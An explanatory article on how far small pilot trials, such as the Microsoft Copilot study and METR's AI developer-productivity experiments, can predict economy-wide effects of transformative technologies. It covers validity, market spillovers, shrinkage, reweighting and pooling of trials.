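# How far small pilot studies can predict the effects of transformative technologies

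## What a pilot study measures and what a forecaster wants to know

A pilot study is a trial of a technology or policy on a limited group, place or period before wide use. Governments pilot welfare payments in a few towns, manufacturers pilot a machine on one production line, and software companies pilot a product with a few hundred customers. Forecasters use the results to estimate what would happen to output, prices and jobs if a whole country adopted the same thing. This is hardest for transformative technologies, which change output, work or prices across the whole economy, because a pilot is usually too small to cause such changes.

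A trial of an AI tool for office workers illustrates the gap between what a pilot measures and what a forecaster wants to know. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms gave half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside the email, document and meeting software they already had. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared the two halves over six months. Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from a baseline of 11.7 hours. Their time in meetings did not change significantly.

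Suppose a forecaster in a finance ministry wants to predict national output and employment in the year when every firm has a tool like this. The trial measured hours spent on email, not output or employment, at large firms that were keen to try the product early. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, so the median worker in the study had a single close colleague with access, about 12% of the team. Hardly any team could rearrange its meetings around a tool that only one or two members had, and the firms' customers, competitors and job applicants had no reason to notice the trial.

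### How a trial isolates an effect

The Copilot study was a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people, tasks or places by chance to a treatment group that receives something or a control group that does not, and then compares the two. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the treatment group without the tool, so the control group stands in for it. The treatment effect is the difference the treatment makes to an outcome, and the gap between the two groups' averages is an estimate of it.

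Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a new tool differ from people who don't. Muller (2014), in *Randomised trials for policy*, describes the gap in outcomes between users and non-users as the sum of the treatment's effect on the people who took it and the gap that would have existed anyway, which is selection bias. Suppose workers who finish ten reports a week adopt an AI tool before workers who finish eight, and the tool adds one report a week. Users then finish eleven reports and non-users eight, but the users would have finished two of those three extra reports without the tool. Assigning the tool at random spreads quick and slow workers evenly across both groups, apart from chance differences, so the selection bias averages out to zero.

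A reader of any trial also has to check what the treatment was. In the Copilot study it was a licence, which workers used in only 41% of weeks on average. Dillon and colleagues estimated that workers who became regular users because of the licence, using the tool in at least half of all weeks, spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email. That is nearly three times the effect of receiving access. Both numbers are correct, but a forecaster who applies the larger one to a whole workforce is assuming that everyone will use the tool as the regular users did.

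### Internal and external validity

The American psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the usual terms for judging such results in a 1957 article on experiments in social settings. Campbell and Stanley (1963) expanded on them in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a handbook for education researchers. A study has internal validity if its result is right for the people and conditions it studied. It has external validity if the result also holds for other people, places, times or forms of the treatment.

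Campbell and Stanley listed twelve things that can spoil a study. Eight are threats to internal validity, such as outside events between the two measurements or participants dropping out of one group faster than the other, and four are threats to external validity. Campbell and Stanley also noticed that a feature that strengthens one kind of validity can often weaken the other. A laboratory trial can hold everything constant except the tool by setting tasks that don't look much like anyone's actual job.

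Campbell and Stanley treated internal validity as the minimum a study needed to mean anything, but called the question of external validity "never completely answerable". That ranking seems to have lasted. Half a century later, Muller surveyed the economics literature and reported that the vast majority of empirical studies, including those in top journals, contained no formal analysis of external validity. He argued that it makes no sense to demand rigour about whether an effect is real and then guess at whether it will occur elsewhere.

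Forecasters face a further difficulty because the number of people who have a treatment is itself one of the conditions of the experiment, which the classic definitions do not make obvious. Campbell and Stanley asked whether an effect would carry over to other populations, settings, treatments and measurements. One of their illustrations is a school principal choosing between the old and the revised edition of a textbook. If a trial in ten schools found that the revised edition raised reading scores, giving it to ten thousand similar schools would probably raise scores by about as much, because one child's reading hardly depends on which book a child in the next town has. But if the outcome is admission to university and the number of places is fixed, the same book, in the same schools with the same children, can have a large effect in the trial and none after national adoption.

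### The part of the effect that a small trial cannot observe

Let Y(d, s) be a person's outcome. The treatment d is 1 if the person has the technology and 0 if not. The saturation s is the share of other people who have it, from 0 (nobody else) to 1 (everybody else).

Most analyses of trials leave out s because they assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that this "no interference" assumption usually fails for infectious diseases, where one person's vaccination affects other people's risk of infection, so vaccine researchers could not leave s out. The idea that an outcome depends on a person's own treatment and on the share of others treated has since spread well beyond vaccines. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, which describes a trial of household health advice in Honduran villages,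 also treats outcomes this way. This is a simplification, since it ignores which others are treated and for how long, but it is enough to separate two quantities.

The trial effect is the average of Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0): the difference the technology makes to a person while few others have it, so that prices, wages and competition stay as they were. The full-rollout effect is the average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which compares a world where everyone has the technology with a world where no one does. Adding and subtracting Y(1, 0) connects them:

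> average of [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)] = average of [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + average of [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

The last term is how much the outcome changes for a person who already has the technology when everyone else gets it too. No small trial measures this change, because Y(1, 1) never occurs in one. Recruiting more people does not help much. Going from 500 participants to 5,000 makes the estimate of the trial effect more precise, but s is still close to zero in a country of millions.

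EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments on governance, gives the example of a job-skills programme, illustrated here with invented numbers. A town has 10,000 workers and 1,000 skilled jobs, so 10% of workers have one. Researchers train 50 workers, and 30% of them get skilled jobs, compared with the 10% who would have done so without training. The trial effect is 20 percentage points. The ten extra jobs came at the expense of the other 9,950 workers, whose chances fell by about a tenth of a percentage point, far too little to detect in any control group. Then the town trains everyone. There are still only 1,000 skilled jobs, so 10% of workers still get one, and the full-rollout effect is zero. The trial was sound, but it could not detect the displacement that cancels the 20-point gain when everyone is trained.

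Employers might create more skilled jobs once skilled workers are plentiful, in which case the effect of a full rollout would be above zero. The effect that a pilot misses can also be positive. Small vaccine trials tend to understate the benefit because a vaccinated person is safer still when everyone around them is vaccinated.

In markets, much of a technology's indirect effect works through prices. Economists use "general-equilibrium effect" for a change that arises because prices, wages, hiring and demand adjust when many people or firms are treated, and "spillover" for an effect on those outside the treatment group. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, proved that a standard trial in a large market recovers the direct effect, which is the difference between treated and untreated people with market prices held fixed. They also showed that the indirect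 effect is the product of three quantities. For a tool that lets freelance translators finish more pages a day, these are how far the tool pushes supply past demand at the old price, how far the price must fall to eliminate each page of excess supply, and how much a given fall in price costs each translator. A standard trial does not measure the responses to price, so the forecaster has to get them from somewhere else.

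This result assumes that other people's treatment affects a person only through prices, and the sum of the direct and indirect effects is a first-order approximation to the full-rollout effect. Such approximations are most accurate when the change is small, which is a drawback when the technology is expected to be transformative.

A trial that starts late, when a share s of the market already has the tool, estimates the average of Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), which is neither the trial effect nor the full-rollout effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a translator earned 100 a day before the tool existed, would earn 130 as its only user, and earns 105 once everyone has it, while a lone translator without it would then earn 60. The trial effect is 30 and the full-rollout effect is 5, but a trial run when nearly everyone has the tool would estimate an effect of about 45.

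### Six questions, in order

Forecasting from a pilot therefore takes several steps, and it helps to take them in a fixed order because each step uses the result of the one before.

1. Is the pilot's own result sound? This is internal validity, and if the answer is no there is nothing to carry forward.
2. Does the result hold for other people, places and tasks?
3. Does it survive ordinary use, when no research team is choosing the tasks, training the users and checking that they use the tool?
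4. What changes when many are treated? This is the missing term above.
5. How do the gains add up? Minutes saved on particular tasks have to become a figure for a whole economy.
6. What changes with time, as the technology improves and people and firms reorganise around it?

Forecasters who leave out a question still assume an answer to it, usually that nothing changes. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, is an unusually clear example because he shows all his working. He gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, averaging about 26 minutes each, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of thirteen AI models. He calculated a gain per task from their speed, projected it forward on the assumption that models keep improving at the same rate, and multiplied it by the share of tasks that AI can affect and by labour's share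 of costs. He estimated that US productivity would rise by about 20% over a decade. This calculation gives explicit numbers for questions 5 and 6. He also states that it keeps the economy's mix of tasks fixed and leaves out general-equilibrium effects, which means he assumes the answer to question 4 is zero.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI and employment, argues instead that nobody should generalise trial findings to the wider labour market or the macroeconomy, because trials usually take place in controlled, artificial settings. The warning is fair, but artificial settings are only part of the problem. The Copilot study followed real employees doing their real work for months, and its value of s was still tiny. A finance ministry also has to plan on some number, so it is probably more useful to keep the multiplication behind Merali's 20% and ask how much a different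 answer to each of the six questions would change the result.

### Why transformative technologies strain every step

A better textbook puts little strain on most of these answers. With a transformative technology, all six become harder, and for related reasons.

If a tool halves the time it takes to prepare a set of accounts, the price of accounting will tend to fall, clients may buy more of it, and some firms will hire while others cut staff. A trial in one accounting firm holds all of this constant, but the forecaster was asked about wages and hiring. It is also harder to add up pilot results across the economy, because the weights in a calculation like Merali's, such as labour's share of costs, describe the economy before the technology arrived, and a technology that reorganises work will change them.

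The workforce can also change after a pilot. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an AI assistant that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, gave to randomly chosen customer-service agents. Customer ratings rose among the weaker agents and fell among the top fifth. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of strong and weak workers, and the trial's average may not hold if firms hire different people once they have the tool. Effects on inequality can also change over time. In many of the cases that Benzell and Myers (2026) modelled in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, improving automation first narrows the gaps between workers and later widens them, so an early trial would measure only the narrowing.

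The least familiar problem is damage to the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how members of the control group may secretly use AI, colleagues in the treatment group may pass on what they have learned, and the developer may update the model partway through the trial. Sometimes people are unwilling to serve as controls at all. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks with early-2025 AI tools than without them. When it began a new round in August 2025, more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason.

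The programmers and tasks missing from the study were probably the ones that AI sped up most. Lower pay may also have driven some people away, since the study paid $50 an hour and the earlier one paid $150. The new data pointed to a speed-up, but METR called them unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger. METR's ideas for fixing the design include shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to tasks that the researchers choose.

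## Judging whether the pilot's own result is sound

Random assignment gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of a trial. A forecaster usually has only one trial, often with a few dozen people, and in a group that small chance can easily put most of the quick workers on one side. The standard error of an estimate measures how far chance typically moves it from the true effect. By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a treatment with no effect would produce such an estimate in only 5% of trials.

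### Why small trials exaggerate

Suppose an AI tool raises output by 5%, and a firm tests it in a small trial with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The estimate is significantly positive only if it exceeds 1.96 × 8, or about 15.7%, which is about three times the true effect. A firm that measured exactly 5% would report no significant effect. If a hundred firms ran this trial, about nine would get a significantly positive result, and the average gain measured by those nine would be about 19%.

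Even if all hundred firms ran the trial honestly, a forecaster who collects published results mostly sees the nine that worked, because vendors advertise successful pilots, journals prefer to print them and managers extend them. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% effect, the firm would need a standard error of about 1.8 points, which would take about twenty times as many participants. A forecaster reading someone else's finished pilot can at least check how far the estimate lies above the significance threshold. A gain of 17% with a standard error of 8 points is suspicious because it is barely above the threshold. An estimate of 60% with the same standard error would be more convincing, because luck alone would hardly ever inflate a 5% effect that much.

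### Shrinkage and where a prior comes from

The usual correction is shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy estimate towards what was plausible before the trial. The forecaster writes down a prior, which is a best guess plus a standard deviation (SD) to express how unsure that guess is, and then averages it with the trial's estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

> combined estimate = prior + w × (trial estimate − prior)
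>
> w = (prior SD)² ÷ [(prior SD)² + (standard error)²]

Suppose a trial estimates a gain of 20% with a standard error of 8, and the prior is 5% with a standard deviation of 5. The weight w is 25 ÷ (25 + 64), or 0.28, so the combined estimate is 5 + 0.28 × 15, or about 9%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 18%. If a trial sixteen times as large, with a standard error of 2, had estimated the same 20%, the combined estimate would be about 18%.

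The answer depends heavily on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 10 points, the same small trial gives 14%, and with 2 points it gives less than 6%. A forecaster who chooses the prior after seeing the result can therefore change the answer considerably, so the prior should be chosen first, from a source that others can check. The best source is usually the full set of earlier trials of similar tools, including the ones that failed. An average of published trials will be too high, because they have already passed through the significance filter.

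Even a careful reader of earlier trials can end up with a bad prior. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) collects the earlier evidence on AI coding tools. Two trials of coding tasks set by researchers found speed-ups of 56% and 21%, and studies of programmers at their ordinary work found output gains of 14% to 51%. Before running their own trial, Becker and colleagues described its design to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted on average that AI would cut completion times by 39% and 38% respectively, but completion times rose.

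### METR's first trial

METR ran this trial between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Every developer worked under both conditions, which removes most of the differences between people from the comparison.

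Fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip also avoided a problem in the earlier studies of ordinary work, which counted output such as lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise those counts just by writing longer code or by leading programmers to split a job into smaller pieces.

When the coin allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude models from Anthropic. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average than tasks without it. Part of that gap was due to chance, because the developers' advance forecasts showed that the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly harder. After adjusting for those forecasts, Becker and colleagues estimated the slowdown at 19%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) from 2% to 39%.

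That interval only just excludes zero, so the winner's curse applies here too and the true slowdown was probably smaller than 19%. How much smaller depends on the prior. The standard error was about 9.4 points. If a forecaster had trusted the earlier studies and expected a 30% time saving, with a standard deviation of 5 points, combining that prior with the pilot's result would give a time *saving* of about 19%. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate would be a slowdown of about 10%.

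A reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, suggests that the wide prior is more realistic. It used the typical variation between trials in medicine and economics to estimate what repeated METR-style trials might find. The central estimate stayed at a slowdown of 10% to 20%, but the 95% range ran from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking almost three times as long. The probability that AI slowed developers down was 66% to 79%. These results are reasonable evidence of a slowdown, but the wide range makes them poor evidence of its size.

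Becker and colleagues also looked for flaws in their own design, checking 21 possible explanations for the slowdown against interviews, surveys and 143 hours of screen recordings. Five seemed to contribute, including the developers' deep familiarity with their projects and the AI's low reliability. The developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was similar with other time measures and statistical methods. They found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings.

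### Novelty and being observed

People may work differently because a tool is new, or because they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). If researchers watch the treatment and control groups equally, the Hawthorne effect largely cancels out of the comparison. It biases the result when the treatment group feels special and the control group doesn't. Drug trials deal with this by giving the control group a placebo, but a pilot of an office chatbot has no equivalent.

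Novelty can inflate a pilot's result. 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, paid for two pilots that used mobile-phone lotteries to raise demand for voluntary male circumcision. Neither worked, but the 3ie staff member who described them thought any gain would have come largely from novelty, which might wear off once everyone had heard the same message.

Novelty can also hide a gain when a tool is complicated, because beginners are slow. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign of improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They also checked whether the experiment had pushed developers to use AI where it didn't help. Some said it had, but they were slowed about as much as everyone else. With only 16 developers, these checks are weak evidence, but neither suggests an artefact big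 enough to explain the slowdown. In a longer pilot, the best check is to plot the effect week by week and see whether it is still changing at the end.

### Self-reported and measured gains

Before METR's first trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The trial found that AI had increased their time by 19%, so they were wrong by about 40 percentage points, and weeks of experience had barely changed their estimate. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at estimating in general. Some said working with AI took less effort, and it seems likely that people partly mistake ease for speed.

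Most of what firms know about the value of their AI tools comes from asking employees. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. When asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, respondents gave medians between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. They also recalled a 1.3x gain for March 2025, midway through the trial that measured a slowdown.

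There are other reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 40-point gap.

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "faster". METR's (2026) note on task substitution gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. AI doubles her coding speed, and she now writes four documents and eight pieces of code a day. Her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If she divides her time sensibly,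 the value of her work has risen by something in between. The gap between the two measures widens when people take on what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they do only because AI has made them quick, such as building a polished dashboard that nobody needed. An employee who reports a threefold speed-up may be right about the tasks she does now and still produce much less than three times the value.

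This can't explain the error in METR's first trial, where the tasks were fixed in advance. The developers seem to have misjudged. A forecaster still shouldn't subtract 40 points from every survey, since that number comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

### METR's second trial

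In August 2025 METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, including agents that can work through a coding task on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The design was the same, with a coin flip for each task.

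| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result is statistically significant. The tools may still have had an effect, since the returning developers' interval also includes a 38% saving.

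METR had a more serious reason to distrust these numbers, because the trial was losing the cases where AI helped most. Some developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the rest held back tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. Others submitted such tasks but didn't finish them if assigned to work without AI, and one developer completed none of his no-AI tasks. The pay cut probably made all of this worse, so METR can't attribute the whole change to better tools.

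A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves 10% of the time on six tasks out of ten and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If developers keep those four tasks out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of 10%, however many developers they recruit.

Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might set an agent to work on one task, spend an hour on something else, and come back to check the result. It's unclear whether the first task took ten minutes or seventy. METR's method depended on developers reporting the hours for each task, and some told METR they no longer knew how to do that.

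METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That conclusion assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gave good reason to doubt their judgement. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, partly tests this assumption. AI saved about 6% of the time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The predictions were therefore somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a large difference. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the best cases in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. As TFD says, this can't truly correct for the missing cases, but it gives some idea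 of how far they could move the result.

### How a useful technology removes its own control group

The second trial's problem would arise with any technology people come to rely on. Early on, few people care whether they end up in the control group. Once the technology is useful, the people who gain most from it are the first to refuse to join a trial that might take it away, so the remaining sample understates its effect. For example, nobody could now recruit a representative group of office workers to spend a year without email.

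The control group also becomes expensive. A single observation of a task that takes 20 hours by hand costs $1,000 at METR's lower rate and $3,000 at its higher one. And the controls may no longer represent the world before the technology. A programmer who has used AI every day for two years may well be slower without it than she was before she started, in which case the trial would measure her dependence on AI along with its benefit.

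The best time to run a clean trial is early, when the tool is still weak and few people know how to use it. By the time the tool is good enough to matter for an economy-wide forecast, a clean trial may be impossible.

### Repairing the design

METR proposed several remedies, each with a drawback. More developers should agree to work without AI for a while if experiments are shorter and better paid, but short experiments can't measure effects on projects that last for months, and the keenest AI users may still refuse. Assigning AI by developer instead of by task would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but some developers would have to give up AI altogether, which METR expects to increase refusals. The estimate would also be noisier, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out.

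Another option is to estimate the no-AI time instead of measuring it. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes a fixed set of tasks with an estimated unaided time for each, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Paid engineers would then do the tasks with the latest AI. Fifty tasks at an hour each would cost about $10,000 per new model.

The weak point is the estimate of unaided time. METR (2026) did something similar with 5,305 records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent, using a language model to estimate how long each job would have taken by hand. The estimates implied time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven employees. On the 34 jobs that people had also estimated themselves, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, and most were too high. METR treats the savings as a soft upper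 bound. In one small sample, 3.5 of 8 pieces of work were ones the employee wouldn't have done without AI.

Forecasters can also skip experiments and study firms as they adopt the technology. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses activity records from 718 firms to compare those that had already adopted AI coding tools with those that hadn't yet, before and after each adoption. The late adopters serve as a control group, so nobody has to persuade firms to join one. But firms aren't randomly assigned to adopt early or late, so the two groups differ in other ways, and there will be fewer late adopters every year.

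Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used no comparison group. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. But AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines, and adjusting for that lowers the estimate to about 2. The old randomised trial is still useful for correcting a newer estimate, although the correction comes from ten developers and tools that are now out of date.

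METR has since studied Anthropic directly and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about 2x its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The study compares Anthropic with its own past, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the result.

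METR has also returned to randomised trials, with a change that avoids the recruitment problem. In the pilot behind *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse to take part or to withhold a task. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x.

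The 1.8x compares the newer model with the older one on a single task, so a forecaster can't use it alone to estimate how much AI helps compared with having none. Repeating the trial for each generation of models would give a series of ratios to multiply together, much as statisticians link yearly price indices. The series would still need to start with a trial in which some people worked without AI. Errors would multiply too, so if each of four ratios were 20% too high, the total would be about twice the true figure.

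## Applying the result to other people, places and tasks

Deaton and Cartwright (2016), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, compare a trial's average effect to average income in the United States in 2013. That figure isn't the average for Wyoming or for 2014, but it helps in estimating those if we know how they differ from it. Similarly, METR's first trial measured the effect of early-2025 AI tools on 16 programmers who knew their projects very well. To estimate the effect on accountants or newly hired programmers, a forecaster has to account for how they differ from that group.

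Several statistical methods can help apply a pilot's result to other people, places and tasks. Stronger assumptions generally give more precise answers, so it makes sense to start with the method that needs the strongest assumption.

### Reweighting

If a tool helps some groups more than others, a forecaster can estimate the effect for each group separately and average those effects using the groups' shares in the target population, the people the forecast is about:

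> effect in the target population = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI writing tool raises novices' output by 35% and doesn't change experts' output. A trial with equal numbers of each would find an average gain of 17.5%. In a national workforce where one worker in five is a novice, the average gain would be 0.2 × 35%, or 7%. Applying the trial's average to the whole workforce would therefore give a forecast two and a half times the true gain, even though the trial itself was sound.

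With more traits, the groups soon become too small to use, since five traits with four levels each make 1,024 groups. Researchers therefore usually give larger weights to participants who resemble the target population, so that the trial's averages match the target's. The estimate becomes noisy if a few participants have to represent a large part of the target. Weighting also cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether, such as nurses in a trial that recruited only office staff.

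Reweighting also assumes that people with the same measured traits gain the same on average whether or not they were in the trial, which nobody can check from the trial alone. EGAP warns that a measured trait may stand in for an unmeasured one that drives the effect. Suppose the writing tool speeds up routine documents by 35% and does nothing for the rest, and managers at the trial firm give all the routine documents to novices. In the trial, novices would gain and experts would not. If routine documents make up half of everyone's work elsewhere, the true gain there is 17.5%, but reweighting by experience gives 7%. The best protection is to randomly assign document types as well as the tool, which would show whether experience or document type matters.

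Some factors that influence an effect's size don't vary within a trial. *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) compares studies of private schooling. The estimated effect on test scores was close to zero in Chile and almost a standard deviation, a very large gain, in Kenya. One plausible reason is that private schools help pupils more where public schools are bad. A trial in a single country can compare rich and poor pupils, but they all face the same public school system, so reweighting the pupils can't show how much that system matters.

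### A test with 111 trials

The best test of these methods comes from Opower, an American company that works with electricity utilities to send households a two-page letter. The letter compares the household's electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and gives tips for saving energy. By February 2013, utilities had tested the letter in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

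Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101. The conditions for this were unusually good because the first ten trials covered 508,000 households across the country, the letter hardly changed from place to place, and Allcott had data on traits such as income, house size and type of heating.

The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites. Reweighting those households to resemble the later ones gave a predicted saving of 1.67%. A second method, which added or subtracted an amount for each measured difference, gave 1.92%, mostly because more of the later homes had electric heating and such homes had saved more. The later sites actually saved 1.26% on average. Applied to the whole country, the two predictions would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million and $920 million.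 Allcott used the second method to predict the effect at each later site separately, and found no correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

Allcott attributes this to site-selection bias, meaning that the places that run the first trials differ from later ones in ways that change the effect. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to adopt the letters early, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had more to save, and added other households later. For-profit utilities mostly waited for proof that the letters worked and then got smaller savings, perhaps because their customers were less attentive. These decisions were reasonable, but they made the early results a poor guide to the later ones.

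Medical trials can also produce results that don't hold at other sites. In the 1990s, two large trials tested surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, using only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. The surgery did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Allcott cites a later study that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have been better off with drugs.

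AI pilots probably have a similar bias. The 66 firms in the Copilot study were large and keen to try the product early, and firms that expect to gain the most have the most reason to volunteer. Selection can also make a pilot underestimate the effect, because a firm that adopts every new tool may already have good software and gain less from another.

### Pooling several trials

A hierarchical model is a way of combining trials that allows places to differ for reasons nobody has measured. It treats each site's true effect as a random draw from a range of possible effects, and each trial's estimate as that true effect plus chance error. The model estimates the average effect and also the site SD, which is how much the true effects vary from one site to another:

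> weight of each trial = 1 ÷ [(site SD)² + (standard error)²]
>
> (forecast SD for a new site)² = (site SD)² + (standard error of the average)²

Suppose four firms test a tool and find gains of 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%, each with a standard error of 3 points. The average is 15%, but the results differ by far more than chance would explain. The true effect's estimated standard deviation across firms is about 8.6 points, so the 95% range for the gain at a fifth firm is roughly −4% to 34%. If the true effect were the same everywhere, the standard error of the average would be 1.5 points and the range would be 12% to 18%. Trials at many more firms would estimate the average more precisely, but the range for a new firm would still be about −2% to 32% because the true effect varies between firms.

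In 2019 the economist Rachael Meager applied a hierarchical model to seven randomised trials of microcredit, meaning small loans to poor households, in countries including Bosnia, Ethiopia and Mongolia. *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics* (Schorfheide and You, 2025) reprints the estimates. The estimated effect on business profits ranged from a loss of about $5 a fortnight to a gain of about $67, adjusted for local prices. The standard errors ranged from $0.22 to $78.

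If the true effect were the same everywhere, the Mongolian trial would get more than 99% of the weight because its standard error was so small, and the combined estimate would be a loss of 32 cents. A simple hierarchical calculation on the same seven figures, rougher than Meager's, gives an average gain of about $4.50 and a standard deviation across sites of about $6. The 95% range for the effect in an eighth country runs from a loss of about $9 to a gain of about $18. That range is too narrow, because seven trials give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation across sites.

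The model still depends on the new site resembling a random draw from the same range as the old ones. In the Opower case, this assumption would have been good enough for predicting savings at a single utility. If the early sites varied as much as all 111 did, the range for one new site would have been about 0.9% to 2.6%, which includes the later average of 1.26%. But the range for the average of many new sites would have been about 1.4% to 2%, which excludes it. A forecaster of national savings needs the average across many sites, which is the figure that site-selection bias distorts most.

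Selective publication causes a similar problem. In *Literature Review and Evidence Aggregation*, Ganong, Garg and Kasy (2026) examined four sets of studies, on job programmes, unemployment insurance, nudges (small prompts such as reminder letters) and cash transfers. They estimated that researchers and journals were 5% to 28% as likely to publish an insignificant result as a significant positive one. After they corrected for this, the average effect was 12% to 21% of the simple average.

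### How well one result predicts the next

Schorfheide and You tested how far readers can trust published standard errors when they apply results elsewhere. They used some studies in a group to build an 80% prediction range for another study's estimate, as if all the studies measured the same true effect, and counted how often the estimate fell within the range.

| Studies | Share of 80% ranges that contained the new estimate |
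|---|---|
| Psychology experiments repeated at 36 sites | 64% to 71% |
| Microcredit trials | 73% |
| Nudge trials by two US government teams | 38% to 42% |

The microcredit figure is based on only 15 predictions, so it could easily differ from 80% by chance. The results of the psychology experiments are more surprising because every site followed the same procedures. For the nudges, the standard deviation across sites was typically about 15 times the average standard error, partly because the nudges differed and some asked people to do quite different things. Schorfheide and You conclude that readers who want to generalise should treat the reported standard errors as too small.

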